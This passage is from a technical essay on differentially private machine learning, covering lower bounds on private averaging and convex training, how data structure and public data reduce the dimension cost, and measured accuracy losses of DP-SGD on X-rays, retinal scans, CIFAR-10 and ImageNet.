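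2. The scores of all n members together average at least d/3 − E. With an exact average the total is even higher, about 2d/3, because each record pulls the average towards itself. An algorithm can lean less towards its data only by becoming less accurate.
3. Privacy limits how far a member can stand out. Replacing one record barely changes the distribution of answers, so a member's average score can be at most about 4ε√E, plus a small term for δ.
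4. There are n members, so their total can be at most about 4nε√E. But step 2 requires a total of about d/3. Both can hold only if √E is at least of order d/(εn), which makes E at least of order d²/(ε²n²).

Dimension matters in step 2. An answer with more numbers must have a larger total correlation with its data, and that total is divided among the same n people. As in the leakage argument, for an answer as accurate as the plain average, each member's share divided by an outsider's spread is about √(d/n).

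The theorem establishes how fast the error grows with dimension, but its constants are too loose to predict the error in a particular case. The proof gives E ≥ d²/(2304ε²n²), which for 10,000 images at 224×224 and ε = 1 is a total squared error of about 0.1. Sampling alone contributes 15, and the Gaussian mechanism adds about 21,000. So the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm with far less error than the Gaussian mechanism at this size, but it does show that any such algorithm's error must eventually grow with the square of d. The hard populations in the proof also have independent coordinates whose means could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and photographs are more predictable than that.

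*On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* (2026) generalizes the tracing argument to any problem where a score has a large total over the data but privacy limits each record's contribution. The paper applies it to estimating tables of variances and correlations in which most entries are zero.

### From averages to training

Training a model can require solving the averaging problem, as Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) show in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. They study convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, and keep the parameters within a region of fixed size. In their hard example, each record is a list of p numbers, each either +1/√p or −1/√p. The loss on a record is minus the inner product between the record and the parameter vector, which can have a length of at most 1. The best parameters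 then point in the direction of the records' average. Any learner with a low loss has found that direction, so the tracing argument for averages applies to it.

The result is that every private learner has some dataset on which its average loss per record exceeds the best possible by at least the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{p}}{\varepsilon n}$$

up to the point where the loss is as bad as it can be. This is the ratio that came out of the arithmetic for DP-SGD. Bassily and colleagues also prove that a noisy form of gradient descent, closely related to DP-SGD, reaches this limit apart from logarithmic factors, so for convex losses in general there is little left to gain from a better algorithm.

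Learning from a sample causes an error of order 1/√n even without privacy. The privacy term exceeds this error once p is greater than about ε²n. Ignoring constants, that threshold is about 50,000 parameters for 50,000 records at ε = 1. The ten-class linear model for 32×32 images has 30,730 parameters, so its sampling error would still be larger than its privacy error. The one for 224×224 images has 1.5 million, and its privacy error would be more than five times its sampling error.

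Deep networks have non-convex losses, but a method guaranteed to work for every loss with p parameters must also work for convex ones, so it cannot beat the bound. However, developers don't need such a general method, and a particular network trained on photographs may be far from the worst case.

A learner that isn't differentially private might still leak very little, in which case the bounds would overstate the conflict between accuracy and safety. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) proves that some convex learning problems have no such middle ground. On these problems, if a learner uses no more data than it needs and its error is below the best private error by more than a factor of about log²(n), an attacker with a low false positive rate can identify a constant fraction of its training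 records. The leak is therefore serious even by standards weaker than differential privacy.

They also found that the conflict disappears in a different kind of problem. In the simplest version, a learner has to find the cut-off that separates small numbers from large ones. No differentially private algorithm can learn this when the numbers can take infinitely many values, yet an ordinary learner can do it while exposing only a few of its records. So a large loss of accuracy under a formal guarantee doesn't always mean that ordinary training would have exposed many people.

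### When nobody knows which directions matter

The bounds above come from data that vary in all d directions. Real data often vary in far fewer, and a developer who knows which ones can add noise only in those. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) show in *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* that without this knowledge, the error can again depend on d.

In Gaucher and colleagues' main example, each of n records has d numbers, but the records vary equally in only k randomly chosen directions. Suppose that d is 150,528 and k is 3,072, roughly as if 32×32 color images had been enlarged to 224×224. A developer who knows the directions adds noise only to those 3,072, and the part of the error due to privacy is of order k/n. If the developer doesn't know them, the records reveal at most n of them. The noise still has to hide the part of each record that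 lies in a direction no other record reveals, and that direction could be anywhere in the full space. Gaucher and colleagues prove that the error is then at least √(dk)/n, which is larger by a factor of √(d/k), or seven in this example.

This penalty depends on data being very scarce. The proof requires n log n ≤ k, which here means fewer than about 500 records. Once n is slightly larger than k, a private algorithm can find the directions exactly and the penalty disappears. If the directions are known and only the amount of variation in each is unknown, the penalty is gone by the time n reaches about the cube root of d, or 53 records in this example.

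A harsher result holds for a developer who wants the error in each direction to be small relative to how much the data vary there. When n is d − 2 or less, a private algorithm that doesn't know the covariance has a probability of at most nδ of keeping this error within any given finite bound. This measure of error, which the leakage score also uses, heavily penalizes any noise in a direction where the data don't vary.

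### What noise in each place has to cover

For an average, d and p are equal, so the bounds can be stated in terms of either. For other models, the number of coordinates to hide depends on where the developer adds the noise.

| Where the noise goes | How many numbers it covers | What an attacker may see without breaking the protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | d for every record | Everything computed from the noisy records | Far more noise in total |
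| Training objective | p, once | The finished model | Mainly convex models |
| Finished parameters | p, once | The finished model | Mainly convex models |
| Gradients | p at every step | The model at every stage of training | Noise grows with model size |
| Predictions | One per class for each answer | The answers only | Each answer uses up budget |

Adding noise to the inputs reduces accuracy the most. In this approach, called local differential privacy, each person adds noise to their own record before handing it over, so nobody has to trust the developer. But the noise has to hide a whole record instead of that record's small share of an average. In the worked example, this makes the noise in the final average √n, or 100, times as large. The noise is then 47 times the sampling error for the 24 answers and about 3,800 times for the large image.

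Noisy records also reduce the accuracy of a classifier that has already been trained. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Zheng, 2025) derives a guarantee from the largest error in every input that leaves the classifier's answer unchanged and the probability that the noise stays within that tolerance. For an input between 0 and 1 with ε = 2 and a common kind of noise, the noise stays within 0.3 about 45% of the time. For a record with 24 such inputs, the probability that the noise stays within 0.3 on all of them is about five in a billion. The guarantee therefore falls exponentially with d, even though a budget of 2 for each of 24 inputs already adds up to 48 for the record. Measured accuracy need not fall as fast, because a classifier's answer can often stay the same when some inputs fall outside the tolerance and the errors partly cancel. Zheng tightens the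 guarantee by allowing a different tolerance for each input, and the theory matches experiments best when there are few inputs.

Adding noise to the objective means adding a random slope to the loss, which shifts its lowest point slightly and unpredictably. Bassily and colleagues report that this does as well as noisy gradient descent for smooth convex losses. It can do much worse for losses with a sharp corner, such as that of the support vector machine, a linear classifier. Rounding off the corner first, as an earlier paper suggested, can leave an error about √n times larger.

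To add noise to the finished parameters, the developer needs to know how far one record can move the minimum of the loss. If the loss curves upwards steeply enough in every direction, that distance has a limit proportional to 1/n. Bassily and colleagues use the noisy result only to find a small region that almost certainly contains the best parameters. They then search that region with a second private method, which is more accurate than using the noisy result alone. *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited* (Arora, Bassily and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar approach for linear models, with a penalty on large weights and Gaussian noise on the result. Neither method carries over to deep networks.

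Adding noise to a network's predictions means covering only a few numbers, but one record could, in the worst case, flip the network's answer from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another, a distance of √2. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard rule then calls for noise of about 6.9 on scores between 0 and 1, which makes the answer useless. A developer can reduce the noise to 0.07 by splitting the data into 100 groups, training a separate network on each and averaging their answers, because one record then affects only one of the 100 networks. But each network learns from a hundredth of the data, and answering 100 questions under the same privacy budget raises the noise tenfold, to 0.7.

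Some researchers tried noise that reduces accuracy less but lacks the guarantee of differential privacy. In 2019, Jinyuan Jia and colleagues proposed MemGuard, which adjusts a model's confidence scores just enough to fool an attacker's classifier. It never changes the predicted class, so the model stays as accurate as before, but an attacker who guesses that every correctly classified record was in the training data still has an advantage equal to the generalisation gap. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, published in 2021 by Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues, described an attack that submits slightly altered copies of a record and measures how often the predicted class stays the same, which tends to happen more for training records. Attacks of this kind, which never use the confidence scores, defeated MemGuard and similar defences. Differentially private noise on predictions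 also protects the predicted class, because that class is computed from the noisy scores.

That leaves the gradients, where DP-SGD adds its noise. Mokhtari and colleagues attribute DP-SGD's popularity partly to its flexibility, since it can train any model whose error changes smoothly with its parameters. It adds noise to p numbers, one per parameter, so the noise does not depend directly on d. In the average of ±1 records, a longer record increased the error in two ways, by adding coordinates and by increasing the sensitivity. In a convolutional network that averages over positions before its last layer, a larger image does neither, because p stays the same and clipping limits each image's gradient to length C regardless of its number of pixels.

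In Mokhtari and colleagues' experiments, the size of the images is only loosely linked to the number of weights in the network. They use the same design of convolutional network for 32×32 photographs and for chest X-rays and eye scans at 224×224. For one method, they halved the number of features that reach the last layer for the larger images, from 4,096 to 2,048, because of limited computing resources. This also halved the number of weights in that layer.

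Larger images can still increase the accuracy lost to noise through the developer's choices about the network and training. They take more computing per record, so a developer may use smaller batches, which can make the noise in each step larger. The developer may also add layers to use the extra detail, which raises p. In a linear model, the parameter count grows with the image regardless of these choices, so going from 32×32 to 224×224 makes the noise vector seven times as long.

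## The case that simple structure in the data removes the cost

The worst-case lower bounds need not apply to photographs, which vary far more in some directions than in others. A developer who knows how they vary can recover some of the accuracy lost to noise.

The 32×32 images were enlarged to 224×224 by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block. The standard noise for an average of 10,000 large images was 38 times the sampling error, against 5.4 times for the small ones. But a developer who knows about the copying can add the noise and then average each block of the result. Averaging 49 independent draws divides their standard deviation by seven, which brings the noise down to 5.4 times the sampling error, the same as for the small images. The averaging uses no privacy budget because it only processes an output that is already private.

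Real photographs contain no exact copies, but many researchers think something similar works for real data and for gradients, because both vary mostly in a few directions. Whether they are right depends on how much harm noise does in the remaining directions and how a developer can identify the directions that matter.

### Equal noise hides the weak directions first

Take an average of n records again, and rotate the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated. Let λⱼ be the population's variance in direction j. The developer adds noise with variance γ²/n in every direction. (Dividing by n puts γ² on the same scale as λⱼ, since the sampling error has variance λⱼ/n.)

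In direction j, a typical record pulls the average by √λⱼ/n. The random error that hides this pull has variance (λⱼ + γ²)/n. Squaring the pull, dividing by that variance and adding up the directions gives the leakage score of a typical record:

$$s\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\gamma^2}$$

Each fraction lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.99 where the data vary a hundred times as much as the noise, 0.5 where the two are equal, and 0.01 where the noise is a hundred times as strong. The sum is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data vary more than the noise. Without noise, the sum is d, as before.

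As a rough model of photographs, suppose that λⱼ is 1/j, so the hundredth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first. The variance of patterns in natural photographs falls with roughly the square of their spatial frequency, which gives about this rate. Suppose also that the noise is as strong as the data in the 1,000th direction. The table shows the effect on an average of 10,000 images.

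| Image | Directions that count without noise | Directions that count with noise | Best advantage without noise | Best advantage with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | about 1,400 | 22% | 15% |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | about 5,000 | 95% | 28% |

The noise adds less error than sampling does in each of the 1,000 strongest directions, so the broad shapes in the average remain visible. Most of the clues that made the large image easy to identify were in faint detail, and modest noise hides them.

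Noise also protects unusual records. Azize and Basu prove a version of the formula for a particular record, assuming independent coordinates, in which the record's squared distance from the mean in coordinate j replaces λⱼ in the numerator. In the earlier example, a trait found in 1% of people added 99 to the sum for someone who has it. With γ² = 0.1, it adds about 9.

*Intrinsic-Dimensional Wasserstein Guarantees for Private Synthetic Measures* (2026) applies a similar idea to synthetic data, which are artificial records released in place of real ones. It starts from a worst-case bound that shrinks only as m^(−1/d) for m data points. With 10,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that factor is 0.997, so the data barely tighten the bound. The improved bound divides the space into boxes, adds the square roots of each box's share of the records, and squares the total. If 99% of the records are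 in one box and the rest are spread evenly over 100 others, the result is about 4, although 101 boxes are occupied.

### Shaping the noise to the data

In the example with the larger images, the noise is weak in any one direction, but it is added in 150,528 directions, so its total variance is 12 times that of the sampling error. A developer who knows how much the data vary in each direction can reduce this total by adding less noise in the directions where they vary less.

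Let λⱼ be the variance of the data in direction j, and νⱼ the variance of the noise in that direction. The total squared error from the noise is Σνⱼ. A typical record stands out to an attacker who knows all the other records by Σλⱼ/(n²νⱼ). If we hold that sum fixed, the error is smallest when νⱼ is proportional to √λⱼ, the data's standard deviation in direction j. Compared with equal noise in every direction, this reduces the total error from d·Σλⱼ to (Σ√λⱼ)², omitting a factor common to both.

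Dagan, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions*, turn this into a differentially private algorithm for a developer who knows the covariance. Leaving out logarithms, the distance between its answer and the true mean is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j}{n}}+\frac{\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}}{\varepsilon n}$$

The first term is sampling error and the second is the error added by privacy. Neither contains d, and Dagan and colleagues prove that no private algorithm can do much better.

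The difficult part was removing outliers, which any such algorithm must do before it can bound a record's influence. Earlier methods located the centre of each coordinate separately, which alone needed about √d records. Dagan and colleagues instead keep only records that lie close to one another, and the number of records this needs does not depend on d. The result requires δ above zero. They show that with δ = 0, the number of records must grow in proportion to d whatever the shape of the data.

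A bound that doesn't include d explicitly can still grow with d, because adding directions adds terms to the sums. The next table shows how many records are needed for the privacy error to fall to the size of the sampling error, with ε = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Variance in direction j | 32×32 image | 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| 1/j | 1,400 | 48,000 |
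| 1/j² | 45 | 95 |

Image size hardly matters in the last row. The middle row is closer to photographs, and there the structure cuts the requirement by a factor of two or three, but the requirement still grows with image size. The 1,000 strongest directions hold 60% of the larger image's variance, but the many weak ones still add up. So a few dominant directions are not enough unless the variance in the rest also falls off quickly or the developer is willing to give up fine detail.

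### Why training can tolerate noise in idle directions

A model only has to predict well, so unlike an average, it doesn't have to be accurate in every direction. Its parameters may be able to move in many directions without changing any prediction.

*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) proves that simple structure in the data helps for generalised linear models. In these models, which include linear and logistic regression, the loss on a record depends on its inputs only through their inner product with the weights. Each record's gradient is therefore a multiple of its inputs, and it remains so after clipping, which shortens a gradient without changing its direction. Noise in a direction orthogonal to every record's inputs doesn't change any prediction on the training data.

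The excess loss is then of order √r/(εn) instead of √p/(εn), where r is the rank of the training inputs, and Song and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The rank cannot exceed n or p. Enlarging images by copying pixels multiplies the number of weights in a linear model by 49 and the old bound by seven, but r stays at 3,072 or less and the new bound does not change. Ordinary noisy gradient descent achieves the new bound, so the developer doesn't need to know about the copying.

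Arora and colleagues improve the result for small ε by proving that the lowest achievable error from privacy is the smaller of √r/(εn) and 1/√(εn). At ε = 1, the second quantity is of the same order as the ordinary sampling error, however long the records are.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Bassily and colleagues, because they keep the parameters within a region of fixed size. Noise in idle directions then uses up part of the allowed length and leaves less for the directions that matter. Song and colleagues let the parameters grow freely, as developers usually do with neural networks.

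However, all these bounds also scale with the length of the records and the length of the best weight vector. Copying pixels makes each image seven times as long and the best weights a seventh as long, so the product of the two lengths stays the same. In other problems the product can grow. In Song and colleagues' hard example, the squared length of the best weights equals the rank, so the loss grows in proportion to r instead of √r. A problem in which thousands of inputs each matter a little can therefore still lose more accuracy to the noise as d grows.

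### Gradients that are almost low-dimensional

Neural networks are not generalised linear models, and their gradients rarely lie exactly in a few directions. In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) replace exact rank with a gradual measure. For k chosen directions, G_k is the greatest length, over all parameter settings, of what remains of the average gradient after its components in those directions are removed. G₀ is the limit on the whole gradient, and G_k falls to zero by k = p. They call a loss with these limits restricted Lipschitz continuous.

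Suppose that G_k is at most G₀/kᶜ for some c above ½, and that the starting parameters are a distance R from the best ones. For convex losses, Li and colleagues prove that the excess loss of DP-SGD is then, up to constants, at most

$$G_0R\left(\frac{\sqrt{k\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}+\frac{1}{k^{c}}\right)$$

for any choice of k. The first term is the cost of noise in k directions, and the second covers the gradient that lies outside them. If the gradients lie exactly in r directions, the second term vanishes at k = r, which gives back the result of Song and colleagues.

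With 50,000 records, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the best k is about 600. This gives a bound of 0.3% of G₀R, slightly below the sampling error of about 0.4%. The general bound, which has p in place of k, is 6.8% of G₀R for a model with a million parameters. Adding parameters raises the general bound but not the 0.3% bound, as long as G_k keeps falling at the same rate.

The proof has to account for noise moving the parameters a distance of order √p. Li and colleagues sort the directions from most to least important and divide them into groups, each twice the size of the one before. The gradient is large in the small groups, but noise moves the parameters little there. The parameters move far only in the large groups, where the gradient is so small that the movement barely affects the loss.

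In an artificial problem with 10,000 records and ε = 2, the loss grew with the dimension when every direction mattered equally, but barely changed when each successive direction mattered less. The gradients spanned the whole space in both cases. The importance of the directions fell at rates of c = ¼ and c = ½, slower than the theorem requires, so the theorem's condition may be stricter than necessary.

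They also tested a real model, DistilRoBERTa, a language model already trained on public text. They adapted about seven million of its parameters to judge whether film reviews were positive, using over 60,000 examples and ε = 8. Accuracy was about 90%, against 92% without privacy. They then collected the gradients from 2,000 training steps, before noise, and found the directions in which these varied most. When they trained again and kept only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions, the model did as well as before, although they still added noise to all seven million parameters.

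I think this is good evidence that the useful signal occupies few directions, but weaker evidence for the theorem's condition. The strength of the kth direction fell roughly as k^(−0.6). If that rate held across all 2,000 gradients, the top 100 directions would contain about four fifths of the gradients' total squared length, and the part outside the top k directions would shrink far more slowly than 1/√k. Some of that remainder is probably sampling noise, since each gradient came from a small batch. Li and colleagues also say that the experiment doesn't fully validate their condition. The model was pretrained on public text, so the result may not carry over to networks trained from scratch.

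### Taking the directions from public data

A developer can also remove the noise in unimportant directions outright. Zhou, Wu and Banerjee (2020), in *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension*, do this with a small set of public examples that need no protection. At each training step:

1. The developer computes the gradients of the public examples and finds the k directions in which they are strongest.
2. The developer computes the gradient of a private batch and adds noise to all p of its coordinates, as in ordinary private training.
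3. The developer discards everything outside the k directions and updates the model with what is left.

The third step doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with about 130,000 parameters on handwritten digits and used 100 public images, which supply at most 100 directions, so the remaining noise is at least 36 times shorter. Accuracy improved substantially over DP-SGD when ε was small.

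For convex losses, the error bound has one term of order k/(εn), with k in place of the parameter count p, and another of order ln(p)/√m, where m is the number of public examples. The second term also includes a measure of the complexity of the set of possible parameters, but it doesn't depend on n, the number of private examples, so collecting more private data can't reduce it.

The theory requires that the public examples come from the same population as the private ones, that the gradients lie close to a few directions, and that there is a clear gap in strength between the k directions kept and those dropped. Zhou and colleagues drew their public images at random from the same datasets as the private ones, which guarantees the first condition but is the easiest case for the method. They also point out that a large public dataset might make the private data unnecessary, because the developer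 could train on the public data alone.

### What it costs to find the directions privately

Without public data, the developer has to learn the structure from the private records, which also uses privacy budget. Gaucher and colleagues show in November 2026 how large this burden can be. Their result is a reply to Dagan and colleagues, whose algorithm needs the covariance in advance.

In the example from the last section, the records vary equally in k randomly chosen directions out of d. Take d = 1,000,000, k = 10,000 and n = 1,000. This meets the condition that n log n is at most k, since 1,000 × ln 1,000 is about 6,900. A single record typically lies √k = 100 from the true mean. Setting ε to 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, the errors are:

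| Method | Distance from the true mean | Records in an equally accurate exact average |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average, no privacy | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| Private, directions known | 13 | 58 |
| Private, directions unknown | at least 100 | 1 |

With 1,000 records, the sampling error is √(k/n) = 3.2. The privacy error is k/n = 10 for a developer who knows the directions and at least √(dk)/n = 100 for one who doesn't. The second developer's answer is about as far from the truth as any one record is. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so these figures are orders of magnitude.

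This increase, by a factor of √(d/k), is largest when k is as small as the condition allows, about n log n. That value of k gives the general result, a penalty of about √(d/n) for not knowing the covariance.

The proof shows how to attack any private algorithm that is too accurate. Gaucher and colleagues first show that, because the algorithm is private, its error must have length at least about k/n within the k directions. But the records reveal fewer than half of those directions, so an error with total length below √(dk)/n can reach this minimum only by leaning towards the revealed directions. An attacker can detect this by comparing the error with a person's record, because the two tend to match better if the record was in the data.

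The penalty disappears once n passes k only because the data in this example do not vary outside the k directions. When data vary a little in every direction, the existing method, by Singhal and Steinke, requires a large enough gap between the strong directions and the weak ones. In photographs, the variance falls smoothly from the strongest direction to the weakest, so there may be no such gap.

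Learning the whole covariance first doesn't solve the problem, because it takes too many records. Gaucher and colleagues cite lower bounds of about d^1.5 records, which is 170,000 for 32×32 images and 58 million for 224×224 ones.

Extra assumptions about the covariance help only partly. *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* assumes that each variable is correlated with at most k others. Without privacy, about k² records are enough to estimate the covariance. Under differential privacy, every algorithm needs at least about k² + k√d, and the best one in the paper needs k² + k^1.5·√d. With k = 10 and d = 150,528, that is 100 records without privacy and between 4,000 and 12,000 with it, ignoring constants and logarithms. Finding only the strongest direction is easier. About k⁴ records suffice if that direction involves at most k variables. Otherwise,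 the number must be at least of order d when δ = 0, and nobody knows whether a positive δ would help.

The difficulty also appears in real data of modest size. In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA*, Yun and Dudeja (2026) took 200 positions in the genomes of 2,504 people and looked for the two directions in which they varied most. Without noise, plotting people along these directions separates them into clusters that reflect their ancestry. The clusters vanish with enough noise to guarantee ε = 0.16 and are still missing at ε = 3.19. They appear at ε = 19, where the guarantee offers almost no protection.

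Part of the trouble may be that the standard guarantee is too pessimistic for this dataset. Yun and Dudeja derive the method's exact leakage for a given dataset in the limit of many features, and simulations on the genome data often came close to their prediction. They also find a range of settings in which more noise makes the directions less accurate without reducing the leakage. A developer who relied only on the worst-case bound could choose such settings without noticing.

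This is consistent with the bounds for training. Gaucher and colleagues measure error in every direction, so all the noise adds to the error. In a generalised linear model, noise in idle directions doesn't affect the predictions on the data, and the developer never has to find out which directions those are. Deep networks fall somewhere in between. Small movements in idle directions may be harmless, but large ones can change what a network computes, because its outputs depend nonlinearly on its weights.

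### Whether harmless public data can reveal the structure

For averages of photographs, some of the structure is already public knowledge: broad patterns vary more than fine detail in almost any collection, which is what JPEG compression relies on. A developer can therefore rewrite each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, without looking at any private data. If those patterns are nearly uncorrelated, the developer only has to learn how much each one varies. An algorithm by Dagan and colleagues for this case privately selects the roughly ε²n² patterns that vary most, shapes the noise for those and adds equal noise to the rest. Gaucher and colleagues prove that this algorithm is close to the best possible. Its accuracy penalty disappears after a few dozen records, even for 224×224 images.

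Gradients offer no such shortcut, because the important directions depend on the network and the task and change during training. The developer needs public examples that resemble the private ones, and these are scarcest for the data that most need protection. *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance* (2023) proposes ranking candidate public datasets by how closely their gradient directions match those of the private data. Its tests include chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. For the skin lesions, the closest public dataset by a separate measure of similarity was a public portion of the same collection. A hospital could create such a portion only by leaving some of its patients unprotected or asking them to consent.

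A poor match can also do harm that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Projection discards whatever lies outside the public directions, so if a rare disease leaves a mark in the private scans that no public image contains, the model may never learn it, however many private scans the hospital adds. Adding noise in every direction is less accurate overall but doesn't remove that mark.

It is still an open question whether simple structure in the data prevents protective noise from making image-generating models less accurate. *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (2026) suggests that diffusion models may succeed on images because images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. The paper leaves for future work how much error would come from learning that hidden structure privately.

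## How much accuracy image models lose

Images have simple structure, so private training should reduce accuracy less than the worst-case bounds suggest, but nobody can calculate from theory how much less. Researchers instead train the same network with and without protective noise and compare accuracy on new images. In these comparisons, the noise lowers accuracy by anywhere from about one percentage point to more than forty.

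### Chest X-rays and eye scans

Mokhtari and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison because they used medical images, which people want to protect. Their first dataset, CheXpert, has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, labeled for five conditions. The second, EyePACS, has 35,126 training photographs of retinas, graded from 0 to 4 for damage caused by diabetes. The researchers scaled all the images to 224×224 pixels and trained a Wide-ResNet, a standard convolutional network, with about 36 million parameters. To protect the images, they trained it with DP-SGD, which clips each image's gradient and adds noise at every step.

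Some runs trained the network from scratch, starting from random parameters. Others first trained it without noise on ImageNet's 1.3 million public photographs, shrunk to 32×32, and then fine-tuned all its parameters on the private images. The table gives the AUC on new images in percent. This time AUC measures how well the network tells images with a condition from images without it, so guessing gives 50.

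| Images and training | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas, from scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Retinas, pretrained | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| X-rays, from scratch | 76.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| X-rays, pretrained | 78.5 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

The noise lowers accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points at ε = 8 and by 6 to 14 points at ε = 1. The smallest loss at ε = 1 was for a network trained from scratch on retinal images. But even without noise, that network was only 12 points more accurate than guessing, and the noise removed more than half of that advantage.

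Pretraining raises accuracy more reliably than it reduces the accuracy lost to noise. On retinal images at ε = 1, the pretrained network is 14 points better than the one trained from scratch, but still 14 points worse than the same network trained without noise.

The accuracy loss is probably larger than the table shows. Mokhtari and colleagues list the best published results without privacy as 95.1 for retinas and 93.7 for X-rays, well above the results of their own noise-free networks. The privacy guarantee also applies to each image rather than each patient. CheXpert has about 3.5 X-rays per patient, so ε = 1 for each X-ray amounts to about ε = 3.5 for an average patient.

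### Why CIFAR-10 makes the cost look small

Research on private training has relied heavily on CIFAR-10, where the losses can look negligible. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) pretrained a Wide-ResNet on ImageNet and fine-tuned it privately on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8. Their networks trained from scratch reached 56.8% and 81.4% at the same ε values.

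Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) explain in *Position* why accuracy figures from pretrained networks are weak evidence of how well private learning works. Every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet, so the pretrained network has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes. Training on the private images mostly helps it handle small, blurry pictures.

Some models can classify private images without training on them. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. It gets 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images right without training on the dataset, so those images have perfect privacy (ε = 0). Mokhtari and colleagues tested a larger public model in the same way and got an AUC of 99.75 on CIFAR-10. The model scored 59.1 on the X-rays and 50.7 on the retinas, the latter about the same as guessing.

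AUC also makes a model look better than accuracy does. The smaller CLIP model that Mokhtari and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 99.75 but an accuracy of about 94.5%.

### The best results without public photographs

The loss of accuracy is clearer when a network is trained from scratch, because everything it learns comes from noisy gradients. On CIFAR-10, De and colleagues reached 65.9% accuracy at ε = 2 and 73.5% at ε = 4, while the same networks exceed 94% without privacy protection. Klause and colleagues soon added a technique of their own to these methods and reached 82.5% at ε = 8.

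The loss on ImageNet is much larger. De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, up from an earlier 6.9% at the looser ε = 13.2. In a 2024 update to their paper, Tramèr and colleagues give 39.39% as the best private result, compared with at least 86.7% for the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone. The private model therefore makes more than four times as many errors. Tang and colleagues built it by training first on artificial images generated by random processes, which contain nobody's data.

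Later work has not changed this figure much. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reached 38.1% with a smaller network and far less tuning. Two other methods filter the noise by combining gradients from successive steps. *DiSK* (2024) reports a new best on ImageNet, compared with the 32.4% of De and colleagues, and *FIBER* (Dm, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports beating earlier methods on several vision and language tasks. The best private accuracy may therefore be somewhat above 39%, but still far below the non-private figure.

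Newer papers do not always report higher accuracy, because many test one idea without the rest of the best-known recipe. The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, from August 2026, is 50.3% at ε = 4, 23 points below what De and colleagues reached four years earlier. Hudişteanu and colleagues got 71.0% from ordinary DP-SGD at ε = 8, and De and colleagues got 79.5% from a network of the same design. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) finds that the added randomness often makes results vary substantially from run to run, so a gain of a point or less from a few runs is weak evidence.

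In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training from scratch at ε = 1, against 92.4% without privacy. If correct, this result would mean that private image models can lose less accuracy than other work suggests. They protect the images but treat the labels as public, a weaker guarantee than DP-SGD's. They randomise the network's ten output probabilities during training and argue that everything computed from those probabilities is then private.

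That argument appears to be wrong. A weight's gradient is the product of an error signal, which the randomised probabilities affect, and the activity the image produces in the layer below, which receives no noise. In the first layer, that activity is the image itself, so the gradients depend on it directly, and Rao and colleagues do not clip them. Until someone repairs the proof, the 83% is not evidence that image models can protect privacy with little loss of accuracy.

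### How five changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10

De and colleagues started with a 40-layer Wide-ResNet that reached only 50.8% validation accuracy at ε = 8. Five changes to the training raised this to 79.7%. A fixed privacy budget limits the number of training steps at a given noise level, so they looked for changes that helped the network learn in fewer steps or averaged away randomness without using more of the budget.

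1. **Group normalisation (50.8% to 66.3%).** Deep networks train well only if the signals in each layer stay at a steady size. The usual method, batch normalisation, rescales each image's signals using the other images in the batch. One image then affects the gradients of others, and clipping can no longer limit its influence. Group normalisation uses only the image's own signals.
2. **Larger batches (to 70.0%).** They raised the batch size from 256 to 4,096 images. The noise goes into the total once per step, so dividing by a larger batch shrinks it.
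3. **Weight standardisation (to 71.2%).** This rescales each filter's weights to a common average and spread. It helps group normalisation to replace batch normalisation, especially with large batches.
4. **Repeated augmentation (to 78.4%).** Each step uses 16 randomly cropped or mirrored copies of every image and averages their gradients before clipping. The image's total influence stays within the clipping limit, so the copies use no extra privacy budget, and the averaged gradient is less erratic. The usual practice of one altered copy per image made accuracy worse.
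5. **Parameter averaging (to 79.7%).** The final model is a running average of the parameters over many steps, so some of the noise cancels. This is free, because the privacy accounting already assumes that the attacker sees the model at every step.

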